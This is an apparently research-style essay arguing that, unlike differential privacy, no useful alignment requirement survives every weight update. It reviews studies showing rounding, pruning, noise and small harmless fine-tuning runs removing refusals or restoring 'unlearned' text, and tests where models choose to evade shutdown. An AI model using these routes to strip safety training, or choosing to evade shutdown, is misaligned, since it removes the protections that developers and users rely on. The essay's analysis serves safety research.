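Fine-tuning on independent data does not weaken the bound, and under stricter conditions it can improve it. In *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018) study training that uses one record per step, adds random noise at every step, and publishes only the final model. They assume that the error being minimised is a smooth, convex function of the weights, roughly a bowl with no separate valleys. Under this assumption, if the step size is small enough, an update never moves two models further apart.

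Compare two training runs that differ only in the t-th of n records. If L is the steepest slope of the error function and η the step size, that record can push the two models apart by at most 2ηL. From then on both runs use the same records, so the gap cannot widen, and every step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ησ. Feldman and colleagues measure privacy loss by Rényi divergence, a way of comparing two probability distributions that converts into ε and δ. For a constant α > 1, called the order of the divergence, hiding a gap d under Gaussian noise with standard deviation s costs αd²/2s². Hiding the entire gap in one step would therefore cost

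$$\frac{\alpha(2\eta L)^2}{2(\eta\sigma)^2} = \frac{2\alpha L^2}{\sigma^2} .$$

The gap is spread over the k = n − t + 1 noisy steps from the t-th record onwards, so each step has to mask only 1/k of it. Because privacy loss grows with the square of the gap, each step loses 1/k² as much as a single step masking the whole gap would, and the k steps together lose 1/k as much. With 10,000 records, the bound for the first record is 10,000 times tighter than the bound for the last. In the (ε, δ) form, ε scales roughly with the square root of the bound, so it would be about 100 times smaller.

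Feldman and colleagues suggest using this to combine private and public data. A developer who trains on the private records first and on m public ones last can get the same guarantee with about √m times less noise at each step. The noise provides the extra protection, and the public records mainly provide more steps at which to add it. In the worst case for their bound, the updates don't move the model and only the noise accumulates.

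None of this improves VaultGemma's guarantee. Google has published θ, so an attacker can ignore any fine-tuned version and study the original. Ordinary fine-tuning also doesn't add the required noise, and a neural network's error is not convex.

Researchers disagree less than it may seem about how much convexity matters. Annamalai constructs a non-convex error function that makes each training step record the results of the earlier ones in the weights, so the final model leaks as much as all the intermediate models together. Therefore, no improvement on the standard bound can hold for every error function. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, drop the convexity assumption but confine the weights to a bounded region and limit how abruptly the error function's slope can change. They prove that beyond a certain point, further steps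 on the private data add nothing to the bound, but they do not claim that neural networks in general meet their condition. Tests in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) suggest that without convexity, the privacy loss for an early record may fall below the standard bound but will level off above zero.

### Was differential privacy the only good definition?

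If alignment researchers have merely not found as good a definition as privacy researchers did, it would help to know what made the privacy definition good. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2026), in *Differential Privacy from Axioms*, ask whether a materially different one was possible. They consider any rule that assigns each algorithm a number for how much privacy it loses, and impose four axioms:

- **Preprocessing.** Reordering the records, or relabelling their possible values before the algorithm runs, does not increase the loss.
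- **No blatant non-privacy.** An algorithm does not count as private if an attacker can use its output to recover about 90% of a dataset whose records would otherwise be almost impossible to guess.
- **Strong composition.** The loss from running many private algorithms on the same data grows more slowly than their number.
- **Linear scalability.** With k times as many records, some algorithm can do the same job with about 1/k of the loss.

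They prove that if an algorithm is private by any such measure, some differentially private algorithm can do the same statistical tasks. The original algorithm need not be differentially private. The replacement may be too slow to run, and it may need far more data. With the best composition known, the number of records goes from n to roughly n², so 10,000 records could become 100 million. Still, the result is evidence that any definition with these properties would have ended up close to differential privacy. Dropping any one axiom allows absurd measures. For example, if the loss may grow in proportion to the number of algorithms, an algorithm that publishes half the dataset counts as private under one measure.

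Closure under post-processing is not among the four axioms, and a useless definition can have it. For example, the preimage proof also works for the version of differential privacy with ε = 0, which *Properties of DP* calls "additive secrecy", but with a large δ this version lets an algorithm publish some people's records in full. Differential privacy and additive secrecy both survive fine-tuning because each limits the difference between the outputs for two datasets, and applying the same function to both outputs cannot increase that difference.

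## Why can no useful requirement on a model's behaviour survive every weight update?

A requirement on a model's behaviour can survive every change to the weights only if every possible model meets it or none does. Such a requirement can't help a developer tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so a useful definition of alignment can't be as durable as differential privacy.

### The proof

Let Θ be the set of all possible settings of a model's weights, and let A be the set of acceptable ones. An update is any function f from Θ to itself. A is closed under f if f(θ) is in A whenever θ is in A. The claim is that A is closed under every update only if A is empty or all of Θ.

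Suppose A is neither. Then some setting a lies in A and some setting b lies outside it. Let f be the constant function

$$f(\theta) = b \quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta .$$

This update takes the acceptable model a to the unacceptable model b, so A is not closed under it. The two remaining cases, where A is empty or is all of Θ, are closed under every update, because the empty set contains no models and no update leads out of Θ.

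In practice, this update means deleting the model file and saving a different model under the same name, which a reader may not consider fine-tuning. The proof also works for updates written the way Qi and colleagues write them, where training adds a change Δθ to the existing weights. If Δθ = b − a, adding it to a gives b. This update destroys no information, since subtracting Δθ from b recovers a.

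The result covers all possible updates, so it does not predict what a typical update does. One bad update is enough to break closure, even if all the others preserve A. If Θ has N settings and A contains K of them, an update preserves A only if it maps every setting in A to a setting in A, and a fraction (K/N)^K of all functions from Θ to itself do so. With a million settings, half of them acceptable, that is one in 2^500,000. This fraction does not predict the effect of training either, because a training run does not pick a function at random, and nearly all of these functions scramble the weights in ways that no training run would. An alignment requirement could fail the test of closure and still survive almost every update that developers make, but only experiments can show how often it does.

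### Why the proof does not apply to privacy

Some training procedures meet a guarantee of ε = 2 and others don't, so the guarantee is not trivial, yet it survives every update to the released weights. This is consistent with the proof, because the guarantee describes the training procedure M, while an update changes only what M has released.

Differential privacy is durable only against changes to M's output. Someone who still had the dataset could replace M with a procedure that copies every record into the weights. If such replacements count as updates, the constant-function proof applies to privacy as well, and the set of private procedures is not closed under updates either.

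The constant function ruins alignment but makes privacy perfect, because its output is b whichever dataset M was run on.

### A model with one weight

Both properties can be checked by hand in a small enough model. Let s be a secret bit, 0 or 1. The training procedure releases a bit w that equals s with probability 3/4. This is the coin-flip survey from 1965 again. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour (2018) use the survey as a worked example for *HyperPCTL*, a logic for stating requirements on random systems, and confirm that its ε is ln 3. Let w be the model's only weight. If w is 1, the model refuses harmful requests, and if w is 0, it complies with them. Then Θ is {0, 1} and the acceptable set A is {1}.

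Only four updates are possible without randomness or new data.

| Update | Chance that the new weight is 1 if s = 1 | Chance that the new weight is 1 if s = 0 | ε | A model that refused now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bit alone | 3/4 | 1/4 | ln 3 | refuses |
| Flip the bit | 1/4 | 3/4 | ln 3 | complies |
| Set it to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | refuses |
| Set it to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |

Flipping the bit swaps the two probabilities, so ε doesn't change, but every model that refused now complies and vice versa. The flip uses no data. It also rules out {0} and {1} as closed sets, leaving only the empty set and Θ, as the proof requires.

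Suppose the new data is a bit v, independent of s, that is 1 with probability r, and fine-tuning flips w when v is 1. The chance that the new weight is 1 becomes 3/4 − r/2 if s is 1, and 1/4 + r/2 if s is 0. With r = 1/4, these are 5/8 and 3/8, so ε falls from about 1.1 to ln(5/3), about 0.5. With r = 1/2, they are equal, so the new weight is independent of s.

No rule for combining v and w can raise ε. Each value of v selects one of the four updates in the table, and none of them makes an outcome more than three times as likely under one value of s as under the other. Because v is independent of s, averaging over v cannot push the ratio above 3. If v were a copy of s, a rule that discarded w and kept v would reveal s. The same independence matters for real fine-tuning data.

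A single noisy bit captures nearly everything about real training that matters for privacy. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, proves that for any private procedure and any two neighbouring datasets, such a bit can stand in for the data. With probability δ, the bit reveals with certainty which dataset was used. Otherwise it is correct with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 3/4 for ε = ln 3 and 0.88 for VaultGemma's ε of 2. A second step draws a model from a distribution that depends only on what the bit revealed, and each model is as likely as it would be in real training. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) proves a related result for several parties who each hold one private bit.

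This simulation reproduces how the released model depends on one record, but it doesn't limit how the model behaves. Every model in the second step's distributions could refuse harmful requests, or every one could comply with them.

### Ranking outputs by what they reveal

The privacy result rests on an ordering that the statistician David Blackwell studied around 1950. A release can be described by a pair of probability distributions, one for the output when s is 0 and one for when s is 1. One release is at least as informative as another if some procedure, possibly a random one, can turn the first output into the second without using s. Post-processing can therefore only lower a release in this ordering or leave it where it is. A constant output is at the bottom, because a procedure can produce it from any release by ignoring that release's output.

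Blackwell proved that one release ranks at least as high as another in this ordering exactly when it is at least as useful in every decision problem (*Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, 2026). Su (2024) describes a simple test in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* for the case of two possibilities. Suppose someone tries to tell from the output whether s is 1, with a limit on their rate of false alarms, such as 5%. One release is at least as informative as another if, for every such limit, it allows a rate of missed cases at least as low.

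*Beyond the Calibration Point* (2024) notes that Blackwell's theorem cannot rank two releases whose curves cross, because each is better at some false-alarm rates. One example is the bit w and a noisy number, which is 0 if s is 0 and 1.1 if s is 1, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who starts with even odds and has to guess s will be right 75% of the time with the bit and about 71% with the noisy number. But the bit never justifies more than 75% confidence, while the noisy number justifies over 90% about 8% of the time. The bit is therefore more useful to someone who has to guess every time, and the noisy number to someone who acts only when nearly sure.

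*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that a measure of privacy survives post-processing if and only if it respects this ordering, meaning that it never assigns more leakage to the less informative of two ranked releases. Such a measure may still assign the same value to two releases that reveal different amounts. Suppose fine-tuning keeps the bit w with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets it to 0. The new weight is 1 with probability 3/8 or 1/8, depending on s, so ε is still ln 3. Yet someone who started with even odds on s learns only 0.06 bits about it on average from the new weight, compared with 0.19 bits from w.

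Some reasonable ways of comparing two distributions cannot provide a guarantee that survives post-processing. Su treats such survival as an axiom that any definition of differential privacy must satisfy, and points out that it excludes Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Multiplying every output by ten makes this distance ten times larger, although nobody has learned anything new. A privacy definition based on Wasserstein distance would compare two runs, as differential privacy does, but a change of units could break it.

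No measure that distinguishes refusal from compliance in this model can survive post-processing. Flipping w and flipping it back are both post-processing, so the original release and the flipped one are equally informative. If a measure cannot increase under post-processing, neither release can have a higher value than the other, so their values must be equal. But a measure of alignment should give them different values, because one release refuses where the other complies.

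### Goals and promises about training

Some writers apply the requirement to the model's goals instead of its behaviour. Let G be the set of weights for which the model's goals are acceptable, and assume researchers have found a sound way to define this. Two models may then give identical test answers even though only one of them has weights in G, so G may be a much better target than a list of approved answers.

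A requirement on a model's goals is no more durable than one on its outputs. Whether a model has a certain goal depends on its current weights, so G is still a subset of Θ, and the proof applies to any subset of Θ. Someone who has the weights can overwrite them without the model's cooperation, even if good goals would lead the model to oppose the change. Its opposition might matter if the developer relied on it to write its own training data or run the training.

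A more promising idea is to make alignment a property of the training procedure, as differential privacy is. The developer could promise that training on D will produce an acceptable model with probability at least 99%:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in A] \ge 0.99 .$$

Now apply an update f to the released model. The proof that privacy survives fine-tuning begins by rewriting a probability in terms of a preimage, and the same step works here:

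$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in A] = \Pr[M(D) \in f^{-1}(A)] .$$

The privacy proof continues because its inequality holds for every set of models, including the preimage, but the developer's promise covers only A. If f maps every model to an unacceptable one, f⁻¹(A) is empty, and the probability of an acceptable model falls from 99% to zero. In the one-weight model with s = 1, the procedure produces a refusing model with probability 3/4, and a flip lowers this to 1/4.

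The developer cannot fix this by extending the promise to every set of models, because a set and its complement cannot both have a probability of 99%. Differential privacy avoids the problem because it requires two probabilities to be close without requiring either to be high, and that can be true of every set at once.

More generally, any requirement on the output distribution of a single run fails in the same way. Suppose some distribution meets the requirement, and the requirement survives every update. Since an update can always return b, whatever its input, the distribution that always gives b must also meet the requirement, for any b. If random updates are allowed too, every distribution must meet it. The 99% promise involves randomness and applies to the training procedure, but it still fails, so neither feature is what makes privacy survive updates.

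### One run or several

Computer scientists distinguish requirements on single runs from requirements that compare runs. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call the record of one run a trace and treat a system as the set of its possible traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of its traces is permitted, so an inspector can judge each run separately. An example is the rule that a program may not write to the network after reading from a file.

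A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so whether one run is acceptable may depend on which other runs are possible. One example is a rule that commands from users with high security clearance must not affect what users with low clearance see. To check a run against this rule, an inspector has to know what would have happened without those commands.

*Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) shows how a system can leak a secret while obeying a rule about single runs. The system receives a public bit and a secret bit, and the rule requires its output to equal the public bit. The rule gives the secret no role, but if the system runs only when the two bits are equal, every output also equals the secret bit. Every run obeys the rule, so the leak is visible only in the full set of runs.

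If a training run maps a dataset to weights, then "never release weights outside A" is a trace property. Differential privacy is a hyperproperty because it compares the outputs for two datasets, D and D′. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour write it as a formula about two starting states that differ in one record. They designed their logic partly because earlier logics for probabilistic systems could not refer to two runs at once. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) gives another example of a hyperproperty, robustness, which requires that small disturbances not push a system far from its expected course.

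Limits on the amount of leakage are hyperproperties too. In *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012) compare two programs that handle a password of two random bits. One reports whether a guess is correct, which reveals 0.81 bits on average, and the other prints the password, which reveals both bits. They prove that if secrets can be arbitrarily long, no finite set of observed runs can disprove that a program's average leakage is below a given limit, because further runs with the same output could always bring the average down.

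Whether a requirement is a hyperproperty or a trace property does not determine whether it is durable. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a service whose average response time over all runs must be under a second. This is a hyperproperty, and anyone can break it by adding a two-second delay to every response.

Trace properties are more durable than hyperproperties under refinement, a common kind of change in which programmers start with a loose specification that permits many behaviours and then remove some of them. Removing runs can never break a trace property, because the remaining runs were all permitted, but it can easily break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs does not depend on it. But a programmer can refine this into a system that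 always outputs the secret. The one-weight model has the same weakness, because removing the runs in which w is wrong leaves only runs that publish s. Some hyperproperties do survive refinement, including one that requires a system to look deterministic to outsiders, but differential privacy depends on noise that refinement can remove.

### When a comparison is not enough

Cynthia Dwork later helped to define fairness in nearly the same way as differential privacy. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose that a system for judging people should treat similar people similarly. Someone first has to decide how similar any two applicants are for the task at hand, which the paper regards as one of the hardest parts. If d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, and M(x) is the distribution of decisions that x can expect, the requirement is

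$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y) ,$$

where D measures how different the two distributions are. Pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, is a special case. The "applicants" are then whole datasets, and the distance between two of them is ε times the number of records in which they differ.

Suppose a bank gives each applicant a credit score between 0 and 1 and measures the distance between two applicants by the difference in their scores. A model with a single weight θ approves an applicant with probability θ times the score, capped at 1. At θ = 1, applicants with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 have approval chances of 10% and 20%. This gap of ten percentage points is the most the requirement allows for them.

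The requirement survives any processing of the decisions, as Dwork and colleagues point out. If the bank reverses every decision, the chances become 90% and 80%, and the gap is still ten points. If it cancels half of all approvals at random, the chances become 5% and 10%, and the gap shrinks to five points. But if someone changes θ from 1 to 5, the chances become 50% and 100%, and the gap grows to 50 points, five times what the requirement allows. The closure proof also applies here. Some models are fair, such as one that gives everybody the same chance, and others are not, so fairness cannot survive every change to the weights.

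The comparison is the same in both cases, but the applicant's details enter at different points. The step that reverses decisions runs after the model has processed the score and receives only the decision. If θ is changed, the new weights are in place before the model processes the score, so its decision can depend on the score in ways the old model's did not, even though both applicants face the same new weights.

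A change to the decisions can also break fairness if it depends on the applicant. Suppose a clerk reviewing the decisions looks up the scores and approves everyone above 0.15. The applicant with 0.2 is now certain to get a loan, while the other still has a 10% chance. Although the clerk acts after the model, the clerk treats the two applicants differently. The Census Bureau's adjustment of its noisy counts caused the same problem for privacy.

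A comparison therefore survives every change of a given kind only if three conditions hold. The protected variable must come before the change and affect the result only through what the change receives. The change must be the same in both cases being compared. Processing must also be unable to increase the measured difference, a condition that Wasserstein distance fails. Fine-tuning a private model on independent data meets all three conditions. The records entered during the original training, and the fine-tuner does the same thing whichever dataset was used. A harmful request, however, reaches a chatbot only after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore break even a requirement that compares the chatbot's answers to two requests, just as changing θ can break the bank's fairness rule.

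## Does the argument break because new data enters or because alignment is a different kind of property?

Rounding a model's weights to save memory uses no new data, so it should leave alignment intact if fine-tuning breaks alignment by introducing new data. If fine-tuning breaks alignment because alignment is a condition the current weights must meet, rounding can break it too.

A model can in principle lose its alignment without any new data, as when flipping the bit in the one-bit model turned a refusing model into a complying one. Engineers round the weights of real chatbots and delete the smallest ones to make the models cheaper to run, and several research groups have measured how this affects safety.

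Under the post-processing theorem, fine-tuning on independent data does not weaken a released model's privacy guarantee. This rules out the simplest form of the new-data explanation, in which new data endangers any safety property. A more careful version holds that each property needs its own condition on the new data, which is independence for privacy and something undiscovered for alignment. This version is consistent with the theorem, but it implies that alignment should survive any edit made without new data, since such an edit cannot violate a condition on new data.

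| Change to the released weights | Privacy of the original records | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Data-free edit, such as rounding | Theorem: the bound survives | Theorem: some edits end it. Measurement: common edits usually remove some refusals and often add others |
| Fine-tuning on independent data | Theorem: the bound survives | Measurement: a hundred harmless examples can remove most refusals, but some training runs do little harm |

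Both privacy entries follow from the post-processing theorem, which requires only that nobody uses the private records again. Some rounding methods adjust the result using sample text, called calibration data. The bound still holds if that text comes from Wikipedia, but the proof no longer applies if the developer takes it from the private records.

A defender of the new-data explanation could object to the theorem about alignment and data-free edits. Its proof replaces the model with a fixed bad model b, which may have been trained on harmful data, so the edit could bring in that data indirectly. Rounding the weights is a fairer test because its rule fits on one line, its only input is the weights, and engineers designed it to save memory.

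### Rounding a model that has "unlearned" a book

Developers usually store each weight with 16 or 32 bits. Rounding to N bits, also called quantization, replaces each weight w in a block with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}} ,$$

where the maximum is over the block. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded the weights of models that had undergone "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning that aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain text, here the Harry Potter novels or a set of BBC news articles. Models unlearned with methods that also try to preserve other abilities kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost. Rounding their weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%.

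The 83% appears to be measured against the original model after the same rounding, which removes some of that model's knowledge too. For one method, the score for reciting the novels word for word was 13.0 before rounding and 75.6 after. The original model scored 99.8, or 85.3 when rounded. So 75.6 is 89% of the rounded original's score, the figure Zhang and colleagues give for this method, but only 76% of the unrounded original's. A simple average of their published scores for recitation and factual questions, all measured against the unrounded original, gives about 23% before rounding and 62% after. The increase is smaller than in the headline figures, but still large.

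The proposed explanation is that unlearning changes the weights very little. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. With 4 bits the step Δ is 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 is rounded to 0. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, both values become 0 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step is about 1.6, and the two values stay distinct. This fits the results, since rounding to 8 bits restored very little of what had been unlearned.

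Rounding added no knowledge of the novels. A model trained on everything except the novels scored 14.3 for recitation before rounding and 13.6 after. The data processing inequality implies that anything the rounded model could recite was already recoverable from the unrounded weights.

The main experiment used plain rounding, which needs no calibration data. Zhang and colleagues also tried two methods that calibrate on general text, and these gave nearly the same results on the news articles. So calibration data cannot explain the recovery.

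Unlearning a book and refusing harmful requests are different tasks, but both are requirements on a model's behaviour. A model can meet the requirement not to recite the book and then fail it after rounding its weights, even though rounding adds no new data.

Rounding does not always have this effect. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, tested a wider range of unlearning methods on the same two collections. For one method, 4-bit rounding raised the recitation score on the news articles from 8.0 to 37.6. For another, which redirects the model's internal activity, rounding lowered the score from 27.2 to 21.8, though it also lowered the original model's score. With their own method, the score for the novels stayed at about 0.9. Zhang and colleagues partly remedied the problem by making larger changes to selected parts of the model.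 In one case, the recitation score for the novels was about 16 after rounding, compared with 76 without the remedy. The remedy was sensitive to its settings, and with some methods it damaged the model's other abilities.

### Refusals after rounding, pruning and noise

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave the same 100 harmful prompts to six chat models with one to eight billion weights. They compared each original with four edited versions. They made two by rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits and two by pruning, which here meant setting the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights to zero. None of these edits requires example text. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer.

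Depending on the model and the edit, between 0 and 14 of the 100 prompts went from refused to answered. With 4-bit rounding, the number was 2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 10 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini. The highest number, 14, was for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, with 20% of its weights removed.

Li and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". They also report how many prompts changed outcome in either direction, so we can work out how many went from answered to refused. For Llama 3.2 1B at 4 bits, 21 outcomes changed and only 5 were lost refusals, so the rounded model refused 16 prompts that the original had answered. New refusals outnumber lost ones in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and edit, equal them in 6, and are fewer in 6.

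The test for a refusal is crude because it counts any reply containing a word such as "sorry", "illegal" or "dangerous". Some of the new refusals may be harmful answers with a warning attached. Still, these edits seem to have moved borderline answers in both directions.

Whether alignment survived such an edit therefore depends on the exact requirement. Many of the edited models would meet a limit on the share of harmful answers at least as well as the originals. But 23 of the 24 edits broke the requirement that the model still refuse everything it refused before.

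*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer loss, using trained classifiers to judge the answers. The original Llama 3 8B complied with 10.7% of requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With 4-bit weights, the rate was 21.0%. With random noise added to every weight at three increasing levels, it was 14.7%, 15.7% and 16.7%. If the requirement had been a rate below 12%, the original would have met it and all four edited models would have failed.

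The noise results are especially hard to explain by new data, because random noise contains no examples, whereas many 4-bit methods use calibration text. But the noise also damaged the model in general, which may account for part of the loss of safety. At the highest noise level, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 8.3 to 20.8, and its average accuracy on general tests fell from 68% to 60%.

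General damage to the model does not seem to explain why rounding raises harmful compliance. Rounding the weights to 4 bits and adding the weakest noise each lowered general accuracy by between two and three percentage points, but harmful compliance rose by ten points with rounding and by four with noise. One possible reason is that safety training, like unlearning, changes the weights only slightly, so coarse rounding may undo some of it.

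How safe the model is before rounding also matters. Liu and colleagues gave the same model 100 more steps of safety training, which lowered its rate on HarmBench to 6.7%. Rounding then raised the rate to 9.0%, still below the original model's rate before rounding.

Some apparent losses of safety after rounding are poor evidence about alignment. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rounded both the weights and the model's intermediate calculations to 4 bits. With plain rounding, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63% to 38% on a multiple-choice safety test and from 68% to 35% on general tests, so the model had probably lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. With gentler methods, the model stayed within six points of its original accuracy on general tests and scored between 52% and 58% on the safety test.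 Those methods used 128 samples of Wikipedia text for calibration, so they were not data-free.

The most striking improvement also relied on data. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of Mistral 7B's weights, which cut its rate of unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.2%. They chose which weights to remove by comparing how active each was during safe and unsafe answers, which requires examples of both. The pruned model also wrongly refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 23%. Rounding the unpruned model to 8 bits left its rate of unsafe answers at 20.7%, well within the margin of error of the original 22.8%.

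Most of these effects are modest, and some are improvements. But the new-data explanation, in its strict form, implies that no data-free edit can end alignment, so a few clear losses are enough to refute it. The explanation that alignment is a different kind of property implies only that such losses can happen, so it is consistent with the many edits that did no harm.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

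Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets weakened the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), other researchers soon found the same with grade-school maths problems. To test how reliable such findings are, Fraser and colleagues removed any questions about safety from two general instruction datasets, then fine-tuned each of two small models on each dataset five times with different random seeds.

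Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled, for every combination of model and dataset. For one model and dataset, the share after four passes over the data ranged from 73% to 82% depending only on random choices in training and sampling. A difference of a few points between two single runs may therefore mean nothing, but an increase that appears in every combination is unlikely to be due to chance.

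In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on as few as 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. The versions were Meta's release and two with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new ones. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in Qi and colleagues' collection that each model answered unsafely.

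| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The figures for ordinary fine-tuning may overstate what a careful developer would see. Fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the score of Meta's release on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 69% to 55%, and few developers would deploy a model after such a drop. With LoRA and the same 100 examples, the score was 68%.

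The 100 examples made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, rather than teaching it how to do harm. Guo and colleagues looked at its internal calculations and found that a signal favouring refusal was still there, but a signal for compliance now outweighed it. Copying the internal state of the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero.

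Narrow data can also have broad effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it then behaved badly on many questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. This makes it harder to find a condition on the data that would preserve alignment, since the subject of the data is a poor guide to which behaviour will change. The finding does not add to the evidence that harmless data weakens safety, because insecure code is not harmless.

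### New data that leaves good conduct in place

New data does not by itself end alignment, because fine-tuning does not reliably make models less safe. In the table above, fine-tuning Meta's release on 100 new examples with LoRA made it slightly safer. Guo and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen 2.5 7B, whose rate of unsafe answers fell from 7.3% to 4.5%. The improvement faded with more data, although Qwen's rate was still only 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

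Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment to examine whether good conduct can come from the earliest stage of training. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. To one model's training text they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and act well. They tested the models on questions that offer an AI assistant two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or evading it, and counted how often each model chose the misaligned one.

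Before any further training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On a separate set of questions that had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. So the second model had learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

Both models then received the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It included more than two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%. Most of the difference between the models remained despite the large amount of new data.

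This is good evidence that new data need not erase earlier good conduct, but weaker evidence about unrelated data. The post-training set included about 150,000 conversations meant to teach safety, so some of it encouraged the same behaviour as the added documents. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost. Their test also asked models to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. They report that the advantage survived some harmless further training but did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

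The content of training data can be a poor guide to its eventual effect, as another of their models shows. They trained it on added documents about AI systems behaving badly. Before post-training, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. After post-training, it did so less often than the ordinary model. They suggest that a model that has seen clear examples of bad conduct may be easier to train away from it.

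### The best case for the data explanation

In practice, fine-tuning does far more damage to alignment than common edits that use no data. Random noise strong enough to more than double the perplexity of Llama 3 8B raised its harmful compliance by six points. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmless examples raised it by 69 points. The tests and model versions differ, but differences in testing are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Random noise spread over billions of weights hardly moves the model in any particular direction, whereas training moves it consistently toward making the new examples more probable.

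Fraser and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the data matters. They kept the questions from the two instruction datasets, replaced the answers with ones generated by Llama 3.2 1B, and fine-tuned that same model on them with the same method as before. The resulting model was far less harmful than the one trained on the original answers. For one dataset, it was safer than the original model after one pass over the data and only slightly less safe after several. They conclude that most of the harm comes from the novelty of the data, in content or format, and little from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

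A short calculation helps to explain why. Let p(y | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to question x. Training on that answer moves the weights in the direction that increases log p(y | x) fastest. If the answers come from the model's own probabilities, the average direction is

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) \;=\; \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p(y \mid x) \;=\; \nabla_\theta 1 \;=\; 0 ,$$

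because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are. At the start, then, training on the model's own answers does not push it in any direction on average. Only the randomness of the particular sample moves it, and repeated passes over that sample may account for the slight decline later on. The datasets' original answers differ systematically from the model's own, so they push it steadily one way.

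The experiment therefore changed two things at once. The original answers were new to the model, and they also moved its weights further and more consistently. A defender of the new-data explanation can reasonably reply that new data does its damage by moving the weights in this way.

New data can also give a model knowledge that no rounding rule can. The model that had never trained on the Harry Potter novels could not recite them after rounding, but anyone could teach it to by fine-tuning it on the novels. The same applies to dangerous technical knowledge that a developer has kept out of the training data. If a model doesn't know how to do something harmful, controlling what data it is later trained on may be the most useful protection available.

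All this supports the causal claim that fine-tuning data usually determines how far alignment declines and what the model can do afterwards. Developers have good reason to act on this, for instance by screening datasets and retesting a model after every round of fine-tuning.

### Cause and proof

The privacy proof fails for alignment at the step that uses an inequality covering every set of released models. A developer's promise that the model will probably be in A covers only A, whether the update is a fine-tuning run or a rounding rule. The claim that the argument breaks because new data enters therefore does not identify the failing step. Alignment lacks the inequality even when the update uses no data, and the privacy proof still has it when the update adds independent data.

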